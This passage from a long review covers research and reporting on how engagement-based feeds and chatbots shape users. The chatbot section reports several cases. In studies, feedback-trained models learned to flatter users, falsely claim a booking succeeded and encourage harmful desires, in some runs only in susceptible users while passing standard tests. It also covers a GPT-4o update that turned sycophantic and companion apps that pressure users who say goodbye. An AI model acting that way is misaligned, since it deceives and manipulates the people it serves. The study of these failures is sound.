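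The posts available from accounts people followed matched their values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30. The values the algorithm promoted had a slight negative correlation with theirs, at −0.15. The typical gap between a value's positions on two lists (the root mean square of $d$) is 7.7 places if the lists are unrelated and 8.3 at a correlation of −0.15, so the algorithm's order was only a little further from people's values than a random order would have been. The algorithm favoured posts about following rules, tradition and the security of society over posts about caring, dependability and concern for everyone.

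| Correlation with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| What the algorithm promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| The same, in a replication | −0.20 | +0.04 |
| What users liked | +0.25 | +0.22 |
| What users reposted | +0.41 | +0.28 |
| What users replied to | −0.07 | +0.06 |

People tended to like and repost posts that fitted their values. This tendency was weaker for replies, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, but X's 2023 code gave predicted replies far more weight than likes. Epstein and colleagues suggest that Democrats argue with posts that offend them, and that the algorithm learns from these replies to show them more such posts. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) goes further and says that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. Epstein and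 colleagues' results don't support that as a general statement, since over 90% of the interactions were likes and reposts.

Epstein and colleagues stress that nobody has tested their explanation causally. They had data on 961 interactions from 149 people, and about 65 of those interactions (6.8%) were replies. Epstein told 404 Media that there may simply be more right-wing content on X. The paper also appears to compare everyone with a single list of promoted values, estimated across the whole sample. If so, Democrats could seem more misaligned because they care less about tradition and conformity, even if the algorithm treated both parties alike.

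Researchers also disagree about what a reply means. Li and Gao count replies as thoughtful engagement because they take effort. In their data, replies made up 46.4% of the engagement with high-credibility posts and 33.0% of the engagement with low-credibility posts that had the same total engagement. Replies could reflect thought in some cases and conflict in others if people discuss news reports but quarrel with politicians. In that case, promoting only posts that are likely to draw replies, which helped credible sources in Li and Gao's simulation, might also promote quarrels.

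X may have dealt with part of the problem. Bier, its former head of product, said that the feed no longer favoured replies. He said the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to ragebait, because angry replies led people to see more of it. According to 404 Media, he said that X had recently given the predictor a 15-fold boost for friends' posts, and that this had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. The code X published in August raises the reply weight only fourfold for posts by mutual follows, so it is unclear what he was describing. If he is right about the result, the 2024 data come from a feed that has since changed considerably.

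Feeds could also take people's values into account directly. Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built controls that let people choose how much weight each value has in their feeds. In experiments with 141 and 250 people, the re-ranked feeds fitted users' values and differed substantially from the engagement-based ones. Epstein, who worked on both projects, told 404 Media that a feed matched to someone's values could become another kind of echo chamber, though he suspects many people would choose to see varied content.

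### A thousand AI agents on X

Morosini and colleagues ran 1,120 AI agents on X for 24 days, starting on election day in November 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4o played 14 personas based on census data and a Pew Research Center classification of American political types. The researchers scheduled eight sessions a day for each account, half on the For You feed and half on the chronological Following feed. An agent could like a post, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. The table shows how much more or less common each type of post was in For You than in Following.

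| Type of post | Share of Following feed | Change, all agents | Change, left-leaning agents | Change, right-leaning agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% | +80.3% | −4.0%* |
| Polarising | 14.0% | +32.3% | +36.9% | +25.8% |
| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% | +18.1% | +8.7% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1%* | −1.4%* | −17.0% |

*Not statistically significant.

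These are relative changes, so a rise of 39.2% takes toxic posts from 3.9% of the feed to about 5.4%, or three more in every 200 posts. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 14% to 70%. Polarising posts, which set groups against each other in a moral conflict, rose more in absolute terms, to about 18.5% of the feed.

The left-leaning agents' For You feeds were much more toxic than their Following feeds, although no agent ever wrote a reply. Users' own angry replies, the explanation that Epstein and colleagues offer, therefore can't be the cause here. X may have treated opening the replies as a sign of interest, much like writing one, or it may have promoted posts that had already provoked other people. The For You feed also includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, whereas Epstein and colleagues looked only at posts from followed accounts.

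The researchers also changed the age, gender or location that X could see or infer for some accounts. Averaged over all the personas, none of these changes had a significant effect after correction for the number of tests. Within single personas, 26 of 252 effects were significant, about twice as many as chance would produce, and they differed in direction. An audit that reported only averages would have missed this, although 20 accounts per group are too few to tell which personas X treats differently.

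All the accounts were new and active around an election, and they were instructed to interact at least once every five posts. GPT-4o may also have misjudged what a conservative or progressive would click. Still, the overall pattern agrees with what Milli and colleagues found with real people in 2023, so the agents' unusual behaviour is less likely to have produced it.

### Comparing YouTube with what people watched

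The audits of Twitter and X used a chronological feed as the comparison. Hosseinmardi and colleagues instead compared YouTube's recommendations with the videos that real people chose to watch. They took the viewing histories of 125 people from a large American panel, deliberately including many who watched far-right channels, and created four accounts for each person. All four accounts first played the same 60 videos from the person's history, so YouTube had the same information about each. One account then played the next 60 videos the person had watched. The other three were "counterfactual bots", of which one picked the top video in the sidebar, one picked a random video from the sidebar and one picked a random video from the homepage.

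On average, the bots watched videos that were less partisan than those the person had watched. The gap was small for centrists and grew with the number of far-right videos in the history. Each far-right video among the first 60 widened the gap by 0.002 to 0.003 on a partisanship scale with a standard deviation of 0.08, so twenty would widen it by roughly half to three-quarters of a standard deviation. Accounts with far-left histories gave similar results.

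In a second experiment, accounts watched 30 far-right videos and then switched to videos from a centrist's history. After about 30 more videos, their sidebar recommendations looked like those of someone who had always watched moderate content. The homepage adjusted more slowly and still included a few far-right videos after 90. Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that what people watch mostly reflects their own preferences and that the algorithm, if anything, makes their viewing more moderate.

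The experiment is good evidence that YouTube was not pushing these viewers toward more extreme videos by default, but weaker evidence about where their preferences came from. YouTube may have recommended some of the videos in the replayed histories, and earlier recommendations may have helped form the tastes the researchers attribute to the user. A mostly moderate list can also contain a few extreme videos that a keen viewer would pick out but a bot choosing by rule would usually miss. What she watches then depends on both the recommendation and her own choice.

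The findings also apply only to desktop viewing after 2019, when YouTube changed its algorithm to reduce what it called borderline content. The bots squeezed months of viewing into two or three days. Hosseinmardi and colleagues doubt this affected the recommendations but could not rule it out.

None of this contradicts the audits of X. Suppose 4% of the posts from accounts someone follows are hostile, as are 6% of the posts in her algorithmic feed and 10% of the posts she opens. The algorithm has raised the share of hostile posts by half compared with the chronological feed, but that share is still lower than among the posts she chooses to open. The comparison with the chronological feed is more useful for deciding whether to switch the algorithm off, while the comparison with her choices helps show whether she would stop reading hostile posts if she did.

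### What creators learn to make

All these audits treat the supply of posts as fixed, but people who post can see what does well and make more of it. Clementson (2026) argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that ranking could change what is available to everyone even if experiments find little effect on individual readers' beliefs. The political scientist Kevin Munger thinks feedback from audiences to producers is by far the largest effect of social media.

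Suppose 50 calm and 50 angry creators each post once a day, and a new ranking rule brings the angry ones more attention. If all 50 angry creators respond by posting twice a day, the angry share of posts rises from 50% to 67%, without any change in creators' styles or readers' opinions. If only five do, it rises to 52%. The size of the effect depends on how many creators respond to attention and how strongly.

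Srinivasan (2023) found that people whose posts went viral more than doubled their output for a month. He then used bots to add AI-written comments to randomly chosen Reddit posts. The people who received them also posted more, though the effect depended on the quality of the comments. Each additional bit of attention had less effect than the one before. *Feedback Shaping* (2021) describes how LinkedIn's engineers estimated how much each creator's future posting depended on feedback, then changed the ranking to direct feedback where it would encourage more posts. Online experiments showed that this increased posting without making the feed worse for readers.

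*How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?* (Mummalaneni et al., 2026) analyses a field experiment on Twitter that showed some users' posts to more people, which brought those users more engagement on average. Responses varied widely, and most users did not respond significantly. The example with five creators is therefore more realistic than the one with fifty, although a few prolific accounts could still matter a great deal.

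These experiments show that attention affects how much people post, but the evidence that ranking changes what they post is weaker. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the feeds collected by Milli and colleagues to see which accounts the algorithm helped. Right-leaning accounts gained visibility, but the advantage disappeared once the researchers controlled for posting style, verification and attention from Elon Musk. Agitating posts and a reply or retweet from Musk were both associated with greater reach. These are correlations, but they suggest that posters of any political leaning had a reason to be more agitating.

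Some creators seem to act on such incentives. In *The Pin of Shame*, Shim and Jhaver (2025) interviewed creators who pin an abusive comment to the top of the discussion to shame its author. Many hoped the resulting row would lead the algorithm to promote their content, and they pinned comments even though they knew they might find it upsetting. *Reply, Delete, or Ignore?* (2026) cites other research in which creators changed what they made because they believed, rightly or not, that algorithms favour provocative content.

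The Montreal AI Ethics Institute says that a 2018 change to Facebook's news feed caused Polish politicians to use more negative messages, and that the head of BuzzFeed complained at the time that the feed was boosting junk and divisive content. Politicians can turn negative for other reasons, so this evidence is less convincing than a randomised trial would be.

Platforms can reward creators with money as well as exposure. In the economic model of *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026), a platform does best by rewarding less able creators only with exposure. For the most able, it holds exposure fixed and adds payments. If real platforms behave like this, changes in ranking should influence small creators most, while the biggest should respond more to payment rules.

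A direct test of whether a platform's algorithm changes what creators make would change which posts get attention for a random group of creators and follow what they make for several months. Studies by Srinivasan and by Mummalaneni and colleagues examined changes in how much attention people received, not in which posts received it. Comparing an algorithmic feed with a chronological one can't measure this effect either, because both contain whatever creators have learned to make. Milli and colleagues note that, for this reason, the long-term effect of Twitter's algorithm on anger and hostility may be larger than the difference they measured.

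## Company documents, court cases and regulators' findings

A platform can randomly assign millions of users to a new ranking rule and run the experiment for a year. Outside researchers usually have to recruit and pay volunteers. With 600 people in each of two groups, researchers can reliably detect a difference of about 0.16 standard deviations, whereas a company with a million in each could detect one of 0.004. Companies publish few of these experiments, so much of what outsiders know about them comes from leaks, lawsuits and investigations. Most of the experiments measure behaviour, so they are better evidence of what makes people use a platform than of what people want.

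### Points for comments and anger

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", mainly exchanges between friends and family. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook but get more out of it. Three years later Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed thousands of pages of internal documents. Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz used them to report in the Wall Street Journal that the change was also a response to a fall in comments, likes and reshares during 2017. Staff feared that people might eventually stop using the site.

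The new formula gave a like one point, an emoji reaction or a plain reshare five, and a substantial comment thirty. It then adjusted the points for how close the people involved were. Before that adjustment, a substantial comment was worth about as many likes as a reply was in Twitter's 2023 code. The weighting had the same weakness, because people also write long comments when they are quarrelling.

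Facebook staff soon reported side effects of the change. Data scientists wrote that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. Political parties in Europe told employees that the change had pushed them towards attacks. One Polish party's team estimated that the negative share of its posts had risen from half to 80%, though the party had an obvious reason to blame an algorithm for its tone. In 2020, staff proposed that the system stop boosting posts it expected long chains of people to reshare. Facebook did this for some health and political content, but Zuckerberg was reluctant to extend it widely if it meant a material loss of meaningful social interactions. The company replied that any ranking system can be exploited, that it had teams working on the problem, and that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed.

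Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus reported in the Washington Post in 2021 that from 2017 Facebook had counted every emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes, so a 3% chance of an angry reaction counted for more than a 10% chance of a like. In 2019 company data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news. After earlier cuts, Facebook set the angry reaction's weight to zero in September 2020. The data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and that their activity on Facebook did not change.

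Facebook promoted angry posts for about three years without needing to, at least judging by user activity, the measure it cared about. Activity stayed the same when the posts became rarer, so users do not seem to have missed them much. The episode is good evidence that one number in a formula can change what people see, but it doesn't show that the angry posts changed anyone's tastes.

In 2016 a Facebook researcher found that 64% of people who joined extremist groups on the platform did so through its recommendation tools. The figure doesn't show how many of them already held the groups' views or would have found the groups anyway.

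### Experiments that change sign after a few months

Companies have a commercial reason to look beyond the next click, because they lose all future clicks from a user who leaves for good. In *Notifications: why less is more* (2022), Meta's analytics team described a test in which Facebook sent some people only the few notifications it judged most useful. These people visited less at first, but over about a year the loss turned into a gain, and they were also more satisfied.

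An example with invented numbers shows why the length of the test matters. Suppose sending fewer notifications immediately cuts visits by 2%, but visits then recover by 0.4 percentage points a month because people are more attentive to the notifications they still get.

| Time since the change | Effect on visits |
|---|---|
| 1 month | −1.6% |
| 5 months | 0 |
| 12 months | +2.8% |

A team that judged the change after a month would reject it. If the team judged every change that way, it would gradually fill the product with features that work only briefly, even if nobody intended it.

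The fullest public account of such trade-offs is *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, which grew out of the workshop of platform experts that Milli and colleagues cite. Non-engagement signals are anything other than clicks and similar reactions, such as survey answers about a post or estimates of its quality. Cunningham and colleagues found strong evidence that ranking by predicted engagement keeps users coming back. They also found that adding quality estimates and survey answers about particular posts can keep even more of them. Approval from people who usually disagree with each other was another useful sign of quality.

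This only partly undercuts the idea that platforms must choose between pleasing users and keeping them. Retention is a better guide than session length to whether users benefit, because people tend to abandon a feed that leaves them worse off. But they may still stay on a platform they wish did not exist, as many of the students on TikTok did. The contributors also knew the industry from the inside and favoured wider use of these signals. Companies are also more likely to publish changes that helped both users and the business.

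Cunningham and colleagues report that changes to ranking can alter how often people say they have had a particular bad experience, such as harassment, but seldom change satisfaction, well-being or polarisation enough for an ordinary experiment to detect. They also report that few people use the controls platforms give them over ranking, although those who do tend to use them in ways consistent with their survey answers.

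Facebook also switched off ranking for a tiny share of users in 2018, Alex Kantrowitz reported in his newsletter *Big Technology* in 2021. These users hid 50% more posts, and the interactions that Facebook counted as meaningful fell by about a fifth. This was probably partly because posts from busy groups filled their feeds. The comparison was uneven, because Facebook had spent years tuning the ranked feed and none tuning the unranked one, but the result supports its claim that ranking removes a lot of material people don't want.

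### The Los Angeles trial

The first of thousands of American lawsuits over addictive design to reach a verdict went before a Los Angeles jury in early 2026. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman identified in court papers as K.G.M., had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. She argued that features such as endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and appearance filters had hooked her as a child and contributed to depression, poor body image and suicidal thoughts. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial, leaving Meta and Google's YouTube as defendants.

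American law largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so the plaintiff's lawyers had to attack the design of the products rather than the content users posted. They showed jurors a message in which an Instagram employee compared the app to a drug and colleagues to "pushers", and a Google document that compared some of the company's products to a casino. They also confronted Mark Zuckerberg with emails from 2014 and 2015 that set targets for increasing the time people spent on Meta's apps. He replied that Meta had since stopped managing its teams by such targets, and that people use a service more when it is valuable to them.

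His second answer is the assumption that Kleinberg and colleagues question, and the emails don't show whether it was true of Meta's apps. A target for more time is evidence of what Meta was trying to achieve, but its engineers could have met it by finding better videos, exploiting weak self-control or giving people new tastes. The remark about pushers is evidence of one employee's opinion of the product and doesn't establish how it affected users.

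Meta's lawyers argued that a troubled family life had caused the plaintiff's difficulties, and that her therapists had not identified social media as the cause. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, distinguished clinical addiction from "problematic use". YouTube said it was a streaming service, not a social network, and that she had averaged only about a minute a day on Shorts, its endless feed of short videos. In a survey that Meta called Project Myst, teenagers who had been through more stressful events reported less control over their use. The defence could take this as a sign that the troubles came first, while the plaintiff could argue that it showed Meta knew who was most vulnerable.

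On 25 March the jury found that both companies had been negligent and had failed to warn of the dangers. It awarded $3 million in compensation, 70% of it from Meta, and another $3 million in punitive damages. Both companies rejected the verdict. Meta said that teenage mental health is too complex to blame on one app, and Google repeated that YouTube is not social media. They asked for a new trial or for judgment in their favour despite the verdict (MyNewsLA, *Meta, YouTube Seek New Trial in Bellwether in Addiction Liability Case*, 2026). The judge refused to overturn the verdict (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*). Meta then appealed (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026), and by mid-July YouTube had also appealed (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026).

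The jury had a narrower question to answer than researchers do. A California civil jury needs nine of its twelve members to agree that a claim is more likely true than not. The companies' negligence only had to be one substantial factor in the harm. The jurors considered one woman's case and each product as a whole, so the verdict doesn't separate the recommender system's effects from those of the notifications or the filters. She also didn't have to prove that anyone had changed what she wanted.

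A day earlier, a jury in New Mexico had ordered Meta to pay $375 million in civil penalties for breaking the state's consumer protection law. That case was mainly about child exploitation on Meta's platforms and the company's public statements about safety, so it provides even less evidence of how feeds affect what people want.

Lawyers on both sides choose which documents a jury sees, and plaintiffs pick the most damaging sentences out of millions of pages. The dispute over Project Mercury, a 2020 Meta study, shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge such material. According to court filings that Reuters reported in November 2025, participants who gave up Facebook for a week said they felt less depressed, anxious and lonely. School districts suing Meta alleged that it had buried the result, while Meta said it had stopped the study because the method was flawed. Meta's objection has some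 merit, because participants who know they have quit may report feeling better simply because they expect to. But the company could have published the study and let others judge the method.

### The European Commission and TikTok

Regulators can demand internal records without a lawsuit. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, very large platforms must assess the risks that their design creates and take reasonable steps to reduce them. The European Commission, which enforces these rules, issued three sets of preliminary findings against TikTok in 2026, as described by Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*

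The European Commission's first set of findings against TikTok, in February, concerned addictive design, including endless scrolling, autoplay and the personalised recommender system. The Commission thought that constantly rewarding people with new videos could put them into "autopilot mode". *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that TikTok called the findings "categorically false" and promised to challenge them by every available means. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide turnover, which would be about $11 billion if TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, reached the $186 billion in revenue it reportedly hoped for at most in 2025. The second set of findings, in July, concerned the protection of minors.

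The third bears most directly on ranking. On 6 November the Commission objected to the "rabbit hole effect" of TikTok's For You feed. The feed recommends more of whatever type of video someone interacts with, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*. The Commission considers this harmful when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image, especially for minors and vulnerable adults. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that officials said no EU regulator had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender system before. The officials also said that TikTok had identified some of these risks in its own assessments but had not analysed them properly.

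Loupia (2026) reports in *C'est quoi ces « rabbit holes » dans lesquels TikTok enferme ses utilisateurs* that TikTok may keep recommending weight-loss videos to someone who has tapped "Not interested" on one. A ranker trained mostly on watch time could do this if that person also lingers on such videos, because it would give more weight to the preference revealed by their viewing than to the one they stated.

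A teenager who was already sad may have looked for sad videos, and a feed that supplied hundreds more could harm her without changing her tastes. The Commission therefore has to establish only that TikTok failed to assess this risk or to take reasonable steps against it, not that TikTok gives people new desires. Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, notes that the Commission's findings resemble Amnesty International's research, which documented feeds drawing children who engaged with mental health videos towards depressive and suicidal content. She wants binding design rules instead of piecemeal fixes.

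As of December 2026, all three sets of findings are still preliminary. TikTok can inspect the Commission's evidence and reply before any final decision. The Commission has not fined TikTok or ordered it to change the feed in these cases.

### Australia's choice of default feed

On 8 September 2026 the Australian government announced a plan to let people opt out of personalised recommendations, leaving the recommender systems themselves unchanged. Platforms would notify new and existing users and ask them to choose a default feed, with or without those recommendations, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *My feed, My Way* (2026).

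Australia's Parliament passed the Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill on 25 November 2026, but as of December no platform yet has to offer the opt-out. According to GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026), the vote gave the communications minister powers to decide which services must offer it and how the controls should work. The government was still consulting on those rules in late November. The wider duty of care takes effect after a 12-month transition. News reports generally described the opt-out as something platforms must now provide. So's *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation* (2026), for example, calls it mandatory.

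The opposition Liberal Party of Australia had likewise objected that the September draft did not itself guarantee the choice ministers were promising. The party also argued that platforms would remove lawful posts to avoid penalties, and that small businesses rely on recommendations to find customers.

A court can fine a company that breaches the duty up to A$109.2 million, or up to 5% of its worldwide turnover if that turnover exceeds A$2.184 billion. In return for the Greens' votes in the Senate, the government also agreed to let people sue platforms that breach the duty (Stan, 2026, *Australia passes online safety law letting users sue big tech*). This could give Australians a clearer way to claim for recognised psychological harm linked to addictive features (Taylor, 2026, *Digital duty of care laws*).

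That route may be narrower for adults. In a commentary on the September draft, the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) pointed out that the duty covered design features such as recommender systems for children but not for adults. GeekRadar's account of the law that passed also links harmful design features to people under 18. Platforms must still write risk assessments every year and identify major design changes, such as endless scrolling, that create new harms, according to Smalley (2026), in *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms*.

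Much will depend on details the minister has yet to settle. A following feed that users have to select again at every visit is a much weaker option than one that stays selected. The European Union already requires very large platforms to offer a feed that isn't based on profiling, and in October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to make that choice last for Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram. Under the Australian plan, the alternative feed would come from friends and creators the user follows, but GeekRadar points out that there is no rule yet on how a service orders their posts. A platform could still put posts with the highest predicted engagement at the top.

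Even a strictly chronological default might change less than its supporters hope. Gauthier and colleagues found that switching off X's algorithm had no significant effect on political opinions, possibly because people kept following the accounts it had led them to. The choice of feed could matter more for new users who had never seen the algorithmic one. The Australian notification would reach both new and existing users, so researchers could compare the two groups if platforms gave them the data. The bill includes provisions on research and data access, and on "sock puppet identities", according to the Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026).

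## Chatbots trained to please and to keep users

A feed can only choose among posts that already exist, whereas a chatbot writes a new reply for the person using it. Suppose a baker takes a flat, dense loaf out of the oven. Her feed can offer a video about flat loaves if somebody has made one. A chatbot can discuss this particular loaf, and can either suggest that she let the dough rise for longer or tell her that it looks charmingly rustic. (A feed of AI-generated videos could combine the two approaches, by learning what holds her attention and then making more of it.)

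A chatbot can also ask whether she wants advice or encouragement, whereas a feed has to infer this from her clicks. Asking should make it easier to act on stated preferences. But a chatbot trained on users' reactions can learn to give whichever answer gets the better reaction, and she may enjoy hearing about rustic loaves more than being told to start again.

### How engagement gets into a chatbot

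Developers can use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training. They can also test several versions and release the one that users return to most. Managers can set goals for session length or daily users, which influence many smaller decisions.

Chai Research, whose app offers chatbots that play friends and fictional characters, has described an unusually direct method. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, trained a second model to predict whether a reply would keep the user talking. In the simplest version, a reply counted as engaging if the user answered it. The chatbot then drafted several replies and sent the one with the highest predicted score:

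$$r^* = \arg\max_{r \in \{r_1, \dots, r_N\}} P(\text{user answers} \mid r, \text{conversation so far})$$

Using a scoring model to choose among drafts can change what users see a good deal, even if the model that writes the drafts stays the same. Suppose one draft in ten contains a hook, such as an unfinished story, and the scoring model always scores drafts with hooks highest. With four drafts to choose from, the user gets a hook 1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34% of the time.

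In tests on the live app, the method made conversations up to 70% longer and increased user retention by more than 30%. Some of that gain probably came from users enjoying the conversations more, since the chatbot was a small model by today's standards and must have written many dull drafts. But the simplest scoring rule is flawed because it counts the last reply in every conversation as a failure, even if that reply says good night to a user who is going to bed.

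### Simulated users who reward bad advice

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examines what a chatbot learns if its developers train it on users' ratings. The researchers used language models to play the users and started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that already had safety training. In each round, the simulated users rated the chatbot's replies, and training made highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The researchers repeated this until user satisfaction stopped rising.

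| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful desire, such as taking drugs | Encourage the desire |
| Booking a trip with a faulty tool | Not mentioning the error | Claim that the booking had succeeded, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice about trying something harmful | A good experience after trying it | Leave out the risks and nudge the user towards it |
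| Political questions | Agreement | Agree with even extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. Models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

In the therapy setting, users already had the harmful desire and the chatbot learned to endorse it, so it didn't change what they wanted. The advice setting comes closer to changing people, since those users were undecided and the chatbot made them more likely to act. Williams and colleagues concede that this setting was unrealistic. Conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, so the long planning horizons that matter in mathematical models of recommender systems had little effect. When the researchers tried horizons of up to ten steps, training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase much.

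Few real users would reward a therapist for recommending drugs, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with a mix of users. Some were "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval, and the rest preferred sound advice. Even when only 2% were gameable, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encourage their harmful desires, while it behaved well with almost everyone else. It still did this when the descriptions did not call them gullible.

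Suppose an ordinary user gives sound advice 1 point and harmful encouragement 0, while a gameable user does the opposite.

| What the chatbot does | Average rating | Share of harmful replies |
|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone sound advice | 0.98 | 0% |
| Encourages everyone | 0.02 | 100% |
| Encourages only the gameable 2% | 1.00 | 2% |

Telling the two groups apart raises the average by only 0.02, but training reinforces even a small gain if it causes no loss elsewhere. The harm is also easy to miss, because after training with 2% gameable users, the chatbot scored about the same as the original model on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear).

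Williams and colleagues then used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before training. None of the four versions of this filter worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, a filter could stop the chatbot from lying about reservations, but the chatbot learned to discourage people from travelling instead, which was harder for the filter to detect. In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed much of the harmful material, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline replies that got through, because the ratings still favoured them.

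Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data was no more reliable. In the therapy setting, it barely reduced harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up 75% of the data, but it improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests.

The researchers designed the simulated gameable users to reward bad behaviour, so the study can't show how many real people would. It does show that a common kind of training can lead a chatbot to find and exploit such people if they exist. Training on paid raters' judgements carries less of this risk, because the chatbot usually knows nothing about the person grading it and so can't tailor its answers to that person's weaknesses.

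### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. In its early assessment, OpenAI believed that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. One of these changes was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

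Training of this kind combines several rewards with different weights, much as X's formula combines several predicted reactions. Suppose the main reward scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, while user approval scores the flattering answer 2 points above the honest one. The honest answer gets the higher total as long as approval has less than half the weight of the main reward. Just above half, the flattering answer scores higher, so a small change in weight can reverse the result.

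A few of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but tests with a small number of users had gone well, and the company released it. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) cite four employees who said that users in these tests preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to return to it daily. A single pleasing reply is less likely to win a return visit than a thumbs-up, but the bad update did better on return visits too.

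Facebook took about three years to stop rewarding angry reactions, whereas OpenAI reversed its update within days. Flattery was probably easier to notice, because people saw it in their own conversations and complained publicly. If the model had flattered only the most susceptible 2% of users, there might have been few complaints. OpenAI's account is good evidence because the company was admitting a mistake. But it did not publish an experiment that removed only the new reward, so we don't know how much of the problem came from the ratings.

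The pressure to please users continued after OpenAI returned to a version from March, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, also seemed to consider too sycophantic. In August it introduced GPT-5, which was less validating, and some users complained that they had lost a friend. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo with a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

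### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

Companion apps offer chatbots as friends, partners or characters. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, audited six of these apps. In each of 200 conversations per app, they had GPT-4o write four messages as a user would, then sent a goodbye and recorded the chatbot's reply. Two of the researchers judged whether each reply was manipulative, for instance by making the user feel guilty or ignoring the goodbye.

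On five of the apps, 37.4% of replies were manipulative. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on well-being, had none.

To measure the effect, the researchers had 1,161 people talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot gave each person one of six replies, and the person could then leave or keep talking. The last column of the table below comes from a separate study, in which 1,137 people read similar exchanges from a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

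| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Further seconds | Intention to quit, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hint that there is one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demand for an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Plea that the chatbot needs the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

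Statistical analysis linked the extra messages to curiosity and anger, not enjoyment. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued and found that three-quarters of the people had repeated that they wanted to leave. A company that measured engagement by counting messages would count these repeated statements as engagement.

The hint about one more thing produced by far the most messages without detectably increasing the intention to quit. A company that tested replies for both outcomes would therefore keep the hint and drop the clingy replies. The effect was about the same after 5 minutes of conversation as after 15, so it did not depend on a long acquaintance.

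All this concerns a minute or two at the end of a conversation, and it doesn't show that anyone wanted to come back. Across three sets of chatbot conversations, only 12% to 23% included a farewell. If 37.4% of the replies to those farewells were manipulative, that would affect about 4% to 9% of all conversations.

The audit can't show whether companies intended any of this. On three of the apps, the researchers talked to popular characters, and a character whose creator made it jealous might beg a user to stay even if nobody had trained it for engagement. Chai had the lowest rate of the five apps, although its researchers had published a scoring rule that counts a polite farewell as a failure. The company may have changed its methods since 2023, but the example is a reminder that we can't predict a product's behaviour from an incentive.

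### Four weeks with a friendly AI

How much people want something can differ from how much they like it. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested whether a friendly AI could cause such a difference. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of one model that differed in how strongly they acted to build a relationship with the user. Participants talked to their version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

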